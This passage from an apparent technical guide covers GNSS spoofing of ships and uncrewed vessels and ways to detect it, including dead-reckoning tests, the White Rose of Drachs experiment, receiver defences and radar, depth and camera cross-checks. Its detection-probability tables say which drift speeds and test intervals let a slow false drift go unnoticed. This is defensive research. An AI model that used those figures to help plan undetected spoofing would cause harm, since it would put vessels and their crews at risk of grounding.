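Interference also happens far from war zones. Late on 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach in California reported GPS outages to the local traffic service. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes a container ship whose reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots and another vessel whose AIS stopped for nearly an hour. The disturbance covered more than 100 miles and ended within an hour. The weather was clear, and all the ships reached port safely. The port's safety committee recorded a GPS test as the likely cause.

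The US Coast Guard publishes a schedule of these tests every month, but Haley and Goward suspect that many mariners had not seen it. An operator can copy the dates and areas into the mission plan, next to the expected gaps in telemetry.

### A false drift that looks like a current

If a boat steers due east and its reported position slides north at 0.2 metres per second, either a current is carrying the boat north or the report is false. The compass and speed log read the same in both cases, so the software can calculate only the sum of the real current and any false drift.

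The response looks ordinary too. A ship sailing at 8.23 metres per second, the speed in one of Bhatti and Humphreys' simulations, needs to turn only about 1.4 degrees to cancel a sideways drift of 0.2 metres per second. Officers routinely make corrections of that size for wind and current.

Bhatti and Humphreys calculated the probability that an attacker could push a ship past its alert limit before a test raised the alarm. They considered false drifts between 0.1 and 1 metre per second, since a faster one would imply an impossibly strong current, and they allowed one false alarm a month. They averaged the probability over all the times the drift could start between two tests. Because it assumes that an attack is already under way, this probability is far higher than the risk on an ordinary voyage.

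With an alert limit of 3 kilometres, the worst drifts took the ship past the limit undetected about 67 per cent of the time, even at the best interval between tests, which was about 100 minutes. The approximate figures in this table use the same settings for current and receiver noise and show why no other interval does better.

| Time between tests | Spread of the prediction | Error that sounds the alarm | Drift of 0.1 m/s missed | Drift of 1 m/s missed |
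|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 80 m | 320 m | About 95% | Almost never |
| 100 minutes | 305 m | 1,060 m | About 66% | About 68% |
| 5 hours | 530 m | 1,680 m | About 40% | About 93% |

With a test every ten minutes, the slower drift adds only 60 metres between tests, less than the ordinary error of the prediction. About fifty tests take place before the boat reaches the 3-kilometre limit, and each has a tiny chance of raising the alarm.

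With a test every five hours, the slower drift is easier to detect. The faster drift covers 3 kilometres in 50 minutes, so most attacks at that speed start and finish between two tests.

At 100 minutes the two risks are about equal. The faster drift needs 3,000 seconds to reach the limit, and a test catches it only after the error has passed 1,060 metres. That leaves about 1,940 seconds in which a test would work, and the tests are 6,000 seconds apart. The chance of missing the drift is therefore:

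1 − 1,940 / 6,000 = 0.68

The slower drift takes more than eight hours, so five tests are run during it. It adds 600 metres in a full interval, about twice the spread, and a test detects an error of that size about 9 per cent of the time. The probability that four such tests all miss it is 0.907⁴, or 0.68. The first test covers only part of an interval's drift, and including it lowers the probability that all five miss to about 0.66.

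A drift at a speed between these two is much easier to detect. At 0.4 metres per second, the reported position moves 2,400 metres in a full test interval, far beyond the alarm distance, and the chance of missing the drift falls to about 20 per cent. An attacker who knows the test interval would avoid such speeds.

The alert limit matters more than any setting. For limits of 400 metres or less, Bhatti and Humphreys found that the worst attack would succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. For limits of 7 kilometres or more, the risk was close to zero for any attack they considered reasonable. The test is therefore a fair safeguard on the open ocean but a poor one in a harbour approach, where a false position does the most harm.

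If the risk is too high, they suggest reducing the uncertainty in the prediction, accepting more false alarms or navigating the approach by another system. They doubt any detector relying on GNSS and the usual dead-reckoning instruments could catch a subtle attack in time. They think comparing radar with the charted coast would help much more, if crews did it properly.

### The yacht experiment

In June 2013 Bhatti and Humphreys used false satellite signals to mislead the crew of the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. The researchers made the yacht's reported position drift slowly sideways, while the captain kept that position within 200 metres of the planned line. He corrected for what looked like a current, and each correction took the yacht further from the planned line.

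The false drift began at 0.5 metres per second. The researchers raised it to 2 metres per second once the yacht was 200 metres off its planned track. At 700 metres they stopped the drift, so that the yacht ran parallel to the track.

They ran their detector on the recorded data, with a test every 250 seconds. The yacht's speed log was broken, so they assumed a constant 15 knots, which was reasonable because the engines stayed at full ahead. They repeated the run with five starting times for the tests. The detector did not catch the slow drift before the yacht was 200 metres off its line in any of the five runs, but it caught the faster drift before 700 metres in four of them.

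The time budget explains the first result:

200 m ÷ 0.5 m/s = 400 seconds

With tests 250 seconds apart, there is time for one or two tests. The reported position moves at most 125 metres between tests, and the alarm distance with these settings is about 163 metres, so a test can raise the alarm only if random error adds to the false drift. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted from theory a 90 per cent chance of missing the worst attack.

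At 2 metres per second, the yacht covered the 500 metres between the two limits in about 250 seconds, so there was time for only one test. If that test came in the first half minute, the slow drift still took up most of the interval before it, and the error was probably too small to detect. This may be why the test failed for one of the five starting times.

The experiment involved one yacht and one attack, and all five starting times used the same recording. But it confirms that an experienced captain at the controls can steer a ship off its route while his display shows it inside the corridor.

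### Detectors that learn the pattern

Bhatti and Humphreys chose a test that works without assuming a shape for the false drift. A test tuned to a known shape would catch that shape sooner, but they warn that an attacker can exploit whatever the defender assumes. Several recent detectors for cars use machine learning to pick up weaker patterns, and they have the same problem.

In *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026) trained a neural network on recordings from a real car, some made under actual spoofing. The network compares the distance and direction between successive GNSS positions with the motion the car's own sensors measured. It uses the difference between the two (the residual), how much the residual has changed since the last reading, and how much that change is itself changing.

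The researchers report an F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacked readings the detector catches, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Their network scored 0.95 on held-out drives from the main dataset and 0.98 on a short separate drive. That drive contained two attacks, which the network flagged three and four readings after they began.

At a new location, where trees partly blocked the sky, the network still caught almost every attack, but it raised false alarms on 12.6 per cent of normal readings, against 0.9 per cent on the main dataset. Two simpler networks raised false alarms on about 9 per cent of normal readings at the new location. The scores for normal and attacked readings hardly overlapped, so the false alarms were mainly due to the alarm threshold, and an operator could probably prevent most of them by resetting the threshold with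 normal logs from the new location.

The survey *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) describes a similar problem on phones. Residuals rose reliably when a strong false signal was present, but they also rose when buildings reflected the real signals or when reception was weak.

In *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN*, Mohammadi, Ahmari and colleagues (2025) addressed errors that build up in small steps. They simulated the attacks by editing the positions recorded in real driving data from Honda. Each step moved the position by 1.41 metres, below the detector's fixed threshold of 1.79 metres, until the total was about 141 metres. A second threshold, which adjusts to the recent spread of the errors, detected these attacks with 98.4 per cent accuracy.

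The false position moved in small but frequent steps. The dataset has 100 readings a second, and the method calculates a displacement from every tenth one. If each step spans one displacement, the false position moved at about 14 metres per second, nearly thirty times as fast as the slow drift on the yacht. The result shows that adding up small errors works, as in the cumulative sum, but it doesn't show that the detector can find a drift as slow as a current.

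*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that takes in both video and text. The model processes four-second clips from the car's front camera, reads the changes in speed, acceleration and turning rate, and describes what the car is doing. If it describes a left turn but the GNSS track shows a right turn, the system flags an attack.

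The researchers trained the model on normal driving and tested it on drives they recorded in Tuscaloosa, Alabama. It recognised manoeuvres with an F1 score of 94 to 95 per cent, against 21 to 25 per cent before training. They then edited the GNSS recordings to simulate attacks. Two versions of the model caught all 10 wrong turns and all 20 clips in which a parked car seemed to move. When the reported position froze while the car drove on, one version caught 56 of 60 clips and the other caught 53.

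These samples are small, and the attacks were simulated. The researchers also say that slow position drift is outside the system's main scope, because the car's manoeuvres still match the false track. The approach suits a monitor that needs to know whether a vehicle has really stopped or turned.

None of these results carries over directly to ships. A car's wheel sensors measure motion over the ground, so if satellite positions show a sideways slide of half a metre per second that the sensors don't, that is a sign of a fault. A ship's log measures motion through water that is itself moving, so any detector that learns from a log and a compass still has to tell a false drift from a real current, however large its network.

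### Defences inside the receiver

A receiver can also test the satellite signals themselves before using them to calculate a position. Currents don't affect this test because it doesn't depend on how the vehicle moves.

One such test uses two antennas. Real satellites are spread across the sky, so their signals arrive from many directions. False signals from a single transmitter all arrive from the same direction. A signal that comes in at an angle θ to the line between the antennas travels further to one of them by:

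extra distance = spacing × cos θ

If two antennas are a metre apart, signals from satellites at 20, 60 and 130 degrees to the line between them travel 0.94, 0.50 and −0.64 metres farther to one antenna than to the other. If one transmitter imitates all three satellites, the three differences are equal. The receivers can't count whole wavelengths, which are about 19 centimetres long, but they can precisely measure the remaining fraction of a wavelength. These fractions usually differ between real satellites, but match when all the signals come from one transmitter.

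Psiaki, O'Hanlon and colleagues, in *GNSS Lies, GNSS Truth*, tested this idea on the same yacht against live false signals. Their detector could sense an attack in a fraction of a second. Sail-World describes a test in which the yacht's GPS receiver showed it veering towards Libya at very high speed, and the detector warned the bridge before the yacht was 20 metres off course. The detector checks only the direction of the signals, so it should catch a slow drift as quickly as a fast one. If the drift is 0.5 metres per second, a detector that responds within a second allows an error of half a metre, compared with 200 metres for the residual test.

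The method needs extra hardware, and its simple form assumes that all the false signals come from one place. Bhatti and Humphreys thought the hardware's size and cost mattered less on ships than on phones or small drones.

A cheaper version uses one moving antenna. *Consumer INS Coupled with Carrier Phase Measurements for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) combines a receiver with inertial sensors that track the antenna's small, rapid movements. Each movement changes the distance to every real satellite by a different amount, because the satellites lie in different directions. In laboratory tests and at Jammertest 2024, a field trial, the method correctly identified whether signals were false up to 90 per cent of the time, and cheap sensors did as well as expensive ones. An error rate of one in ten is too high for an alarm that goes straight to an operator, so software would have to wait for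 several results to agree.

Another defence lets the receiver check where the data in the signal came from. Satellites broadcast navigation data, including their orbits and clock corrections, which a receiver needs to calculate a position. Galileo, the European satellite system, now adds cryptographic proof of origin through Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). Public testing began in November 2021 and the operational service on 24 July 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*.

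OSNMA makes it much harder to forge satellite data, but it authenticates only the data in the message, not the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its position. So a genuine message that arrives late still passes the check. Authentication therefore works best alongside a test of the signal's direction or strength.

Adoption of OSNMA has only begun. In early 2026, Inside GNSS described a shift from building the service to getting receivers to use it. Aldeen and colleagues note that most autonomous vehicles on the road have older hardware that can't process OSNMA's authentication data. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), future versions will cover more of Galileo's own data and add authentication for GPS navigation data. The centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication adds another layer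 of protection* mentions work to include OSNMA in the standards for civil aviation receivers.

These defences help remote operators only if the vehicle sends the results to shore. The telemetry should show how many satellites the receiver has authenticated, whether its spoofing check has failed, and the current source of the reported position. Operators should also know what the vehicle will do next, since an autopilot that loses its satellite position may stop, hold its heading or carry on along an estimated track.

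## Checks against charts, depth, radar, weather and sight

The seabed, the coast, lighthouses and shore transmitters don't move, so a position measured from any of them can distinguish a false drift from a real current, which a compass and a speed log can't do. A forecast is a weaker check because it gives no position, but it costs almost nothing and covers almost every sea.

### Wind and current forecasts

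An operator can estimate the current from a vessel's telemetry even if no instrument on board measures it. Subtracting the vessel's velocity through the water (from the compass and log) from its GNSS velocity leaves the current plus any error in the three instruments. A forecast gives the operator a second value for the current.

Suppose a vessel steers due east through a current forecast to run south at 1 knot. It should drift 1 nautical mile south every hour, but its reported positions show no southward drift, which implies a current of zero. The forecast has a standard deviation of 0.3 knots, so after an hour the gap between the expected and reported positions is 3.3 standard deviations.

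The gap grows over time, but waiting doesn't help if the forecast is wrong by a steady amount, because the effect of that error grows just as fast.

| Time | Missing drift | Uncertainty, steady forecast error | Ratio | Uncertainty, new error each hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 nm | 0.30 nm | 3.3 | 0.30 nm | 3.3 |
| 2 hours | 2 nm | 0.60 nm | 3.3 | 0.42 nm | 4.7 |
| 3 hours | 3 nm | 0.90 nm | 3.3 | 0.52 nm | 5.8 |

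Waiting helps only if forecast errors vary from hour to hour and partly cancel. Errors in current forecasts tend to last for hours, so the steady column is safer to use.

A ratio of 3.3 looks convincing only if the 0.3-knot uncertainty is right. Chance would produce a ratio that large in about one in 1,200 cases. If the real uncertainty is 0.5 knots, the ratio is 2, which chance would produce in about one in 22 cases.

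A position fix from another source shows whether the report, the forecast or both are wrong, because its error doesn't grow with time. With a radar fix accurate to 60 metres, the missing drift is 5 times the fix's error after ten minutes and 31 times after an hour. If the fix agrees with the report, the forecast was wrong. If it puts the vessel a mile to the south, the report is false. If it falls halfway between, both are wrong.

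Tidal streams are a partial exception because they reverse direction. If the forecast has the stream running south at 1 knot now and north at 1 knot six hours later, but the implied current is zero both times, no steady forecast error can explain the mismatch. However, this check takes six hours, which is a long time to wait for evidence of a problem.

Operators can measure a forecast's uncertainty by comparing the forecast current with the implied current on voyages where another source confirmed the position. EIN Presswire's *Sailing into the Future* describes a US Navy trial off Mississippi in July 2026, in which a very small uncrewed vessel called C-Star met currents stronger than forecast. A forecast model may average over an area several kilometres wide and so miss the stream in a narrow channel.

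Compass error can also look like a current. At 15 knots, an error of 1° takes a vessel sideways at 0.26 knots, almost as much as the forecast uncertainty in the example. Reversing course distinguishes the two, because a current pushes the vessel in the same compass direction on both legs, while a compass error takes it to the same side, port or starboard.

The effect of wind must be estimated separately. The NTSB's estimate for the Royal Majesty is equivalent to a current of about 2 per cent of the wind speed, or a third of a knot. This barely exceeds the uncertainty of a forecast, so the test above would probably not have raised an alarm there. On the Rosco Poplar, the forecast would have been enough to cast doubt on the sideways stream the pilot was correcting for.

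The operator should get the forecast ashore, directly from the weather service, because a "current" shown in the telemetry usually comes from GNSS. The forecast also depends partly on GNSS, because the operator looks it up for the reported position and time. This dependence matters where the current changes over a short distance, such as around headlands.

In shallow water, a vessel can measure its movement over the ground directly with a speed log that bounces sound off the seabed instead of off particles in the water. Marine Technology News' *Autonomous Navigation* describes a manufacturer's trial of the SPRINT-Nav, an inertial unit that uses such a log. The unit drifted 1.8 metres over a 35-kilometre run without GNSS. If the GNSS track shows a sideways slide that the seabed track does not, the slide is false, whatever the current. The method fails when the seabed is out of range, and any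 error in the starting position carries over into every later position.

### Depth

Charts give depths from a low-water level, so the operator has to add the tide:

expected reading = charted depth + height of tide − depth of the sounder below the surface

If the chart shows 12.0 metres at the reported position, the tide is 2.3 metres and the sounder is 0.5 metres below the surface, the sounder should read 13.8 metres. If the chart is accurate to 0.5 metres, the tide to 0.2 and the sounder to 0.1, the combined uncertainty is √(0.5² + 0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.55 metres. A reading of 9.6 metres would be off by more than seven times that, so either the position or the chart must be wrong.

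How well depth fixes a position depends on the slope of the seabed:

position error = depth error ÷ slope

A depth uncertainty of 0.55 metres corresponds to a horizontal distance of about 27 metres on a slope of 1 in 50, and 550 metres on a slope of 1 in 1,000. If the seabed rises at 1 in 50 towards the sandbank south of the survey boat's line, a boat 150 metres too far south would find 3 metres less water than expected, which is easy to notice. Over a flat seabed, the reading would match the chart wherever the boat was. It would also match if the boat had moved along a depth contour, so a series of readings along the track is much better evidence than one.

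Software can match a series of depth soundings to a map of the seabed. Bhatti and Humphreys point out that maps with metre-level detail cover only a tiny fraction of the seabed. They cite results suggesting that 20-metre detail may be enough for positions accurate to about 10 metres, if the seabed is varied enough. They also warn that a sounder measures only the depth directly below, so it cannot detect a rock ahead.

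Tide heights can come from tables or a gauge in a nearby port, but wind and air pressure can shift the real level by tens of centimetres. In the C-Star trial, the vessel held its position and recorded depth, and the team reconstructed the tidal curve from the readings, which suggests a check for places without a gauge. But if a vessel uses GNSS to hold its position, a false drift in the GNSS position would move it over a sloping seabed and distort the curve.

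Sending depth readings ashore is no longer difficult. In June 2026 the uncrewed vessel PIONEER worked 16 to 20 nautical miles off Plymouth for more than 100 hours, and MarineLink's *ACUA Ocean USV Collects 100 Hours of Continuous Multi-Domain Data* (2026) reports that it streamed its survey data in real time. The operator should ask for the raw depths, since some survey software adjusts them using the height of the GNSS antenna.

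A ship's radar can also estimate depth, because waves slow down in shallow water. A wave 50 metres long travels at about 8.8 metres per second in deep water and 6.6 where the water is 5 metres deep. According to the defence publisher Janes, the Royal Navy tried software on its survey craft HMS Magpie that estimates depth and surface current from the wave echoes on an ordinary navigation radar. The software can map an area without the ship sailing over it. The current estimate is less useful for checking GNSS, because a moving ship's radar measures the waves' motion relative to the ship. To get the current, the software needs the ship's speed over the ground, which usually comes from GNSS.

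### Radar against the charted coast

Many electronic chart displays can lay the radar picture over the chart. If the position is right, the radar echoes from the coast should line up with the charted coast.

Crews often don't trust this. According to Bhatti and Humphreys, the two pictures frequently fail to line up even when nothing is wrong, and many crews either don't use the overlay or wouldn't accept it as evidence against their position. They give three causes, and rough numbers show how large each can be:

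- On a beach that slopes at 1 in 50, a 3-metre tide moves the water's edge 150 metres.
- On a chart at a scale of 1:50,000, a coastline drawn half a millimetre wide covers 25 metres.
- A bearing error of 1° moves an echo 87 metres sideways at a distance of 5 kilometres. Errors in the radar's ranges and the ship's own position add to this.

A crew that sees a 100-metre mismatch every day will reasonably learn to ignore it. Checking whether the mismatch has changed is more useful, and software is better than a person at noticing a change.

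Dagdilelis, Blanke and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection*, took this approach on a vessel in Danish coastal waters. Their software takes the nearest radar echo in each direction and calculates its distance from the closest charted shoreline. It then searches for the position and heading that fit best overall, allowing for stray echoes. The residual is the distance between this position and the GNSS position, and the software raises an alarm when the residual's pattern changes.

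The difference between position fixes from the shoreline and GNSS positions had a standard deviation of 61 metres. A second stage that matched echoes to charted buoys cut this to 21 metres, but many routes have no suitable buoys, so the researchers left that stage out of the alarm. The alarm detected a simulated spoofing attack that they added to data from the sea trials.

A spread of 61 metres is no better than that of the dead-reckoning test, but the radar fix doesn't restart from the last GNSS position, so a slow drift shows up as a growing difference between the two positions. If the spread applies on each axis, the alarm distance for one false alarm in 10,000 tests is about 260 metres. A false drift of 0.2 metres per second takes 22 minutes to cover that distance, while the cumulative sum in the dead-reckoning test could take nearly two hours to detect it. The survey boat could still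 reach the sandbank, 200 metres from its line, before the radar alarm.

The accuracy of a radar position depends most on how much land the radar can see. *Radar Navigation Performance and Final Report* (Bozeman, Nguyen and Alam, 2021) tests a US Navy system called RadarNav on data from crewed vessels. RadarNav uses terrain maps to simulate what the radar would show from many possible positions, compares these images with the real one, and discards the positions whose images match poorly.

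| Test area | Conditions | Typical (root-mean-square) error |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish islands | Very close to shore, land on all sides | 35 to 63 m |
| California | Usually within 500 m of shore, land on one side | 74 to 93 m |
| Hawaii | Ship seldom within 5 km of land | 181 to 481 m |
| Norfolk, Virginia | About 2 km off low, flat land, weak radar | 961 m |

RadarNav also gave a live estimate of its own error. The estimate was larger than the real error in all thirteen runs, and about three times as large on average. A planning tool that predicted the error before a voyage gave figures about 18 times too low on average. An operator should therefore use the live estimate to decide how much to trust a fix.

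Radar matching stops working when the coast is over the horizon. Bhatti and Humphreys put the range of a ship's radar at about 20 kilometres. Matching can also fail very close to shore, as it did for short periods in Sweden when steep shores hid everything behind them. Matching against a long, straight coast gives the distance offshore but not the position along the shore.

### Radar matching on uncrewed vessels

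Nobody on an uncrewed vessel looks at the overlay, so a mismatch that a navigator might have spotted goes unseen. Cambridge Pixel's *Radar-only Autonomous Navigation in GPS Denied Environments for USVs* includes this point in a description of the company's own product. Small uncrewed vessels usually use radar only to avoid collisions. The company's software also uses it to estimate position, by simulating a radar picture from public terrain data on a 30-metre grid and shifting the simulated position until the picture fits the real one. It can use this estimate to check GNSS or replace it.

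Published accuracy figures for uncrewed vessels are scarce. *Radar based positioning for unmanned surface vehicle under GPS denial environment* (University of Portsmouth, 2017) describes a system that combined radar with a camera and kept the error under 30 metres in coastal waters, even in poor visibility. In October 2026 the company Voyant demonstrated radar map-matching on a Kraken K3 Scout, an uncrewed vessel, in the Solent for the UK Ministry of Defence. MarineLink's *Voyant Demos GPS-Denied Navigation on Autonomous Vessel for UK MOD* (2026) gives no accuracy figure, so the trial is evidence that the method runs on such a vessel, but not of how accurate it is.

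The manufacturer Navtech Radar advertises centimetre-level accuracy for its short-wavelength radar, which compares its scans with a radar map made beforehand. This method could suit a ferry on a fixed route.

The radar map can depend on GNSS. *Absolute Position Fixing Using live-streamed Radar data in ASTERIX format* (2025) describes early results from a system on a vessel of Trinity House, one of the lighthouse authorities of the British Isles. The system learns the latitude and longitude of conspicuous radar echoes while GNSS is available. If GNSS drifts slowly during this time, the error goes into the map, and radar fixes will later match the false position. A map from a separate survey avoids this. Software that searches only a small area around the reported position has a related weakness, because the true position may lie outside that area.

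The vessel can send the operator the distance to the nearest echo on each of 360 bearings instead of the whole radar picture. This takes less than a kilobyte per sweep, and software ashore can do the matching on a computer that faults on the vessel can't affect.

### Bearings and shorelines by camera

Two bearings to charted objects give a position. Suppose the boat's camera shows a lighthouse on a bearing of 330° and a church tower on 040°, and the chart puts the tower 3,000 metres due east of the lighthouse. If the boat is a distance d south of the line between them, the lighthouse is d × tan 30° to its west and the tower d × tan 40° to its east. Those two distances add up to 3,000 metres:

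d × (0.577 + 0.839) = 3,000, so d = 2,118 m

The boat is 2,118 metres south of the lighthouse and 1,223 metres east of it.

An error of 1° in a bearing moves its line sideways by 43 metres at the lighthouse's distance (2,446 metres) and 48 metres at the tower's (2,765 metres). The error in the fix also depends on the angle at which the lines cross, here 70°:

√(43² + 48²) ÷ sin 70° = about 69 m

With the same distances and a crossing angle of 20°, the error would be about 190 metres. Good landmarks are therefore close to the boat and well apart from each other.

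The operator can also test a reported position by calculating what the bearings from it should be. If the boat reports a position 150 metres north of the real one, the lighthouse should bear 328.1° and the tower 042.1°. The measured bearings differ from these by 1.9° and 2.1°. With an uncertainty of 1° in each, q is about 7.8. A value that high would occur by chance once in 50 tests, which justifies another check but not yet an alarm.

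A camera that covers 60° with 1,920 pixels can resolve 0.03°, so the camera is seldom the main source of error. It measures angles from the bow, and the software adds the heading to get a bearing. The heading should come from a gyrocompass, because a satellite compass would make the check depend on GNSS again. A steady heading error of 1° would move the fix in the example by 56 metres without any sign of a fault. A third landmark usually reveals the error, because the three lines no longer meet at a point.

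The larger risk is misidentifying the landmark. An operator who looks for the charted tower nearest the reported position may match it to the wrong building. Mistakes are less likely at night because each lighthouse has a charted flash pattern. A light with coloured sectors, like the one that revealed the Rosco Poplar's error, needs no calculation.

Far from land, a navigator can find a position from the stars or the Sun, but must know the correct time. Bhatti and Humphreys calculate that a clock error of 5 seconds shifts the longitude by 0.02°, which is over 2 kilometres at the equator. A sight timed by a clock that follows GNSS therefore still depends on GNSS.

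Fog stops all these methods from working. In a project on autonomous ships in ports, the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) lists other problems with camera positioning, including scenes with little texture, changes in light and water on the lens.

Close to shore, software can use the whole waterline as a landmark. In *The Coastline as a Structural Constraint*, Benham and Mangelson (2026) ran an uncrewed boat along three stretches of water in Hawaii, nearly 5 kilometres in all, and compared the shoreline it detected with one traced from satellite images. With lidar, which measures distance by laser, the position error was 4.5 to 8.1 metres. With a single camera it was about 11 to 14 metres, compared with 32 to 43 metres when the same camera system ran without the shoreline match. The boat was never more than 67 metres from land, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate the method would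 be for a ship a mile out. In earlier work they review, a camera system's error on a calm river grew from about 1 metre near the bank to over 20 metres in the middle.

A surface's appearance can also mislead the software. One image-labelling model, trained on 350 pictures from a small part of one site, later labelled parts of a sandy beach as water. General-purpose models with no local training did better.

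### Shore radar and pictures from above

A shore radar measures range and bearing from a surveyed point, so its error grows with distance. An operator usually has to arrange access with the port beforehand, and should check that the port's display shows the radar echo itself, since many displays merge radar with AIS into one symbol.

The vessel's radar transmissions offer another way to locate it. *Evaluation and Optimization of Positional Accuracy for Maritime Positioning Systems* (2024) describes sensors at known positions that log when a radar beam hits them. A radar that turns 24 times a minute sweeps 144° a second. If its beam passes two sensors a quarter of a second apart, they are 36° apart as seen from the vessel. A third sensor gives a second angle, which fixes the position. The sensors need a common clock, because a timing error of one millisecond shifts an angle by 0.14°. If that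 clock comes from GNSS, interference along the coast can disrupt the check.

An aerial drone can also watch a boat from above. In the trials in *Scalable Aerial GNSS Localization for Marine Robots* (2025), a drone's camera located small marine robots to within 0.5 to 3.5 metres under good conditions. But the drone gets its own position from GNSS, so it may not be an independent check. If someone is spoofing the whole area, the drone and the boat may both be wrong.

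Satellite images owe nothing to the vessel's equipment. Ordinary cameras need daylight and a clear sky, while radar satellites work at night and through cloud. Radar images displace moving ships, however, by an amount that depends on the ship's speed towards or away from the satellite. For a ship 800 kilometres from a satellite that travels at 7,500 metres per second, a speed of 5 metres per second towards it gives:

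800,000 × 5 ÷ 7,500 = 533 m

In satellite radar images, a moving ship appears beside its wake, and an analyst can use the gap to correct most of the error in its position. The images may be hours or days apart and take time to arrive, so they can establish where a ship was but will rarely help prevent a grounding.

### Other vessels and traffic services

The crew of a nearby vessel can see things that the boat's sensors don't detect, such as a fishing net dragging behind it. If they measure the boat's range and bearing by radar, the operator has an independent position, provided it isn't calculated using the other vessel's GNSS. A position relative to a landmark, such as "half a mile north of the harbour light", is therefore better evidence than a latitude and longitude. A traffic service that relies on AIS may only be repeating the position the boat broadcast, so the operator should ask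 what the service's radar shows.

Bhatti and Humphreys don't consider comparing radar echoes with other ships' AIS positions a trustworthy check, because AIS is easy to manipulate and its positions come from GNSS. The comparison can still expose the simplest spoofing, in which one transmitter gives every receiver in range the same position. A nearby ship's AIS position then matches the boat's own, while radar shows that ship, for example, 2 miles away.

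AIS data from many ships can show whether there is GNSS interference in an area. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026) applied this idea to about 966 million messages from Korean coastal waters. Such a service can give an operator reason to distrust GNSS, but it doesn't provide an alternative position.

IALA's *Report on the Workshop on future radionavigation and radiocommunication systems* (2026), from the international organisation for lighthouses, buoys and other aids to navigation, concludes that there is no common method for detecting and reporting interference. It calls countermeasures against AIS spoofing urgent. A method for authenticating AIS messages exists, but ships and shore stations have not yet widely adopted it.

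### Positions from other radio signals

In 2010 the US Coast Guard shut down Loran-C, the system that showed the Royal Majesty's true position. But Kassas's *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* lists the UK, France, Saudi Arabia, Russia, South Korea and China as countries deploying or modernising similar long-range radio navigation. IALA counts eLoran, the modern version of Loran-C, among the systems still in development, and considers that lighthouses, buoys and other physical marks remain a primary means of navigation.

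Another system in development is R-Mode, in which a ship measures its distance from shore stations by timing their ordinary maritime signals. One version, VDES-R, uses the data system that is extending AIS. ESA's *NAVISP Demonstrates VDES-R Accuracy in GNSS-Interfered Romanian Waters* (2025) describes a test off Constanța in July 2025 that happened to coincide with real interference. Mobile phones on board showed the vessel inland when it was a kilometre offshore. VDES-R errors stayed below 10 metres, and its positions agreed closely with radar positions. This was one demonstration in one place, but it took place under the conditions in which a ship would need a backup to GNSS.

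Such a system has to keep its transmitters synchronised. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so a timing error of 33 billionths of a second produces a distance error of 10 metres. GMV (2026), which led the Romanian project, reports that special timing units supplied by a German waterways authority and an EU agency synchronised the transmitters. Before relying on a radio system, an operator should find out where its clocks get their time and how long they stay accurate if GNSS fails at the transmitters.

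Receivers can also use signals not designed for navigation. Kassas, whose laboratory develops such receivers, reports using mobile phone masts to locate drones with errors of less than a metre and aircraft with errors of about a metre, without help from the network operators. His team has also obtained metre-level positions from Starlink satellites and navigated a ship off Greenland by communication satellites, though he gives no accuracy figure for the ship. At sea, phone masts reach only coastal waters. Mobile networks commonly take their time from GNSS, so the same question about clocks applies to them.

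### How the sources compare

The table lists sources from most to least independent. "High" means the evidence would still be usable if the vessel's sensors, software and data link failed. "Medium" sources use little or no GNSS but rely on the vessel's computers, its data link or outside clocks.

| Source | Independence | Accuracy | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shore radar | High | About 15 m for the survey boat's harbour, worse with distance | Ports and some busy channels |
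| Radar range and bearing from another vessel | High, if measured from a charted object | Roughly 100 m, depending on distance | When a willing crew is nearby |
| Satellite image | High | Tens of metres at anchor, hundreds under way before correction | Hours or days apart |
| Current forecast | High, if obtained ashore | No fix; an error of 0.3 knots adds 0.3 nautical miles an hour | Nearly everywhere |
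| Radar against the charted coast | Medium | 35 to 60 m among islands, up to 1 km off flat land | Within about 20 km of land, in most weather |
| Two camera bearings | Medium, with a gyrocompass | About 70 m at 2 to 3 km | Clear weather, charted landmarks in view |
| Shoreline by lidar or camera | Medium | 5 to 14 m | Tested only within 70 m of shore |
| Echo sounder against chart and tide | Medium | About 27 m on a 1-in-50 slope, useless on a flat seabed | Well-charted shallow water |
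| Seabed-tracking log | Medium; usually starts from a GNSS position | 2 m over 35 km in a maker's trial | Where sound reaches the seabed |
| Shore radio signals such as VDES-R | Medium; depends on the transmitters' clocks | Under 10 m in one trial | Trial areas |
| Other ships' AIS | Low | A few metres when true | Busy waters |

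## Checking that the task is being done

A survey boat can be in the correct position without mapping the seabed, so the operator needs separate evidence that it is doing its task. The easiest way to get this is to check the telemetry against limits and milestones. Software that learns the normal pattern of each reading can detect faults that the limits miss. Both methods rely on the boat's own readings, so the operator also needs evidence of the result from somebody else.

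### Limits and milestones

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the sonar draws 40 watts while sounding and 8 watts on standby. An alarm that triggers above 60 watts protects the battery but wouldn't detect an idle sonar. An alarm that triggers outside 30 to 50 watts between 10:00 and 10:20, when the boat is scheduled to be on its line, would detect it. Many limits in practice are like the 60-watt one, because engineers set them to protect equipment.

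Milestones show whether the task is progressing as expected. If the sonar starts at 10:00 and takes five soundings a second, its file should hold about 3,000 by 10:10 and 6,000 by 10:20. A "survey complete" message is weaker evidence that the survey was done, because it may mean only that the program reached its last step.

A sensor's power and its count of readings can both look normal when the data are worthless. If a plastic bag covers a boat's sonar, the sonar keeps running and the count keeps rising, but every depth is recorded as 0.4 metres. Waves lift and lower the boat, so raw depths should vary by at least a few centimetres, and an alarm can go off if they stay constant for 30 seconds.

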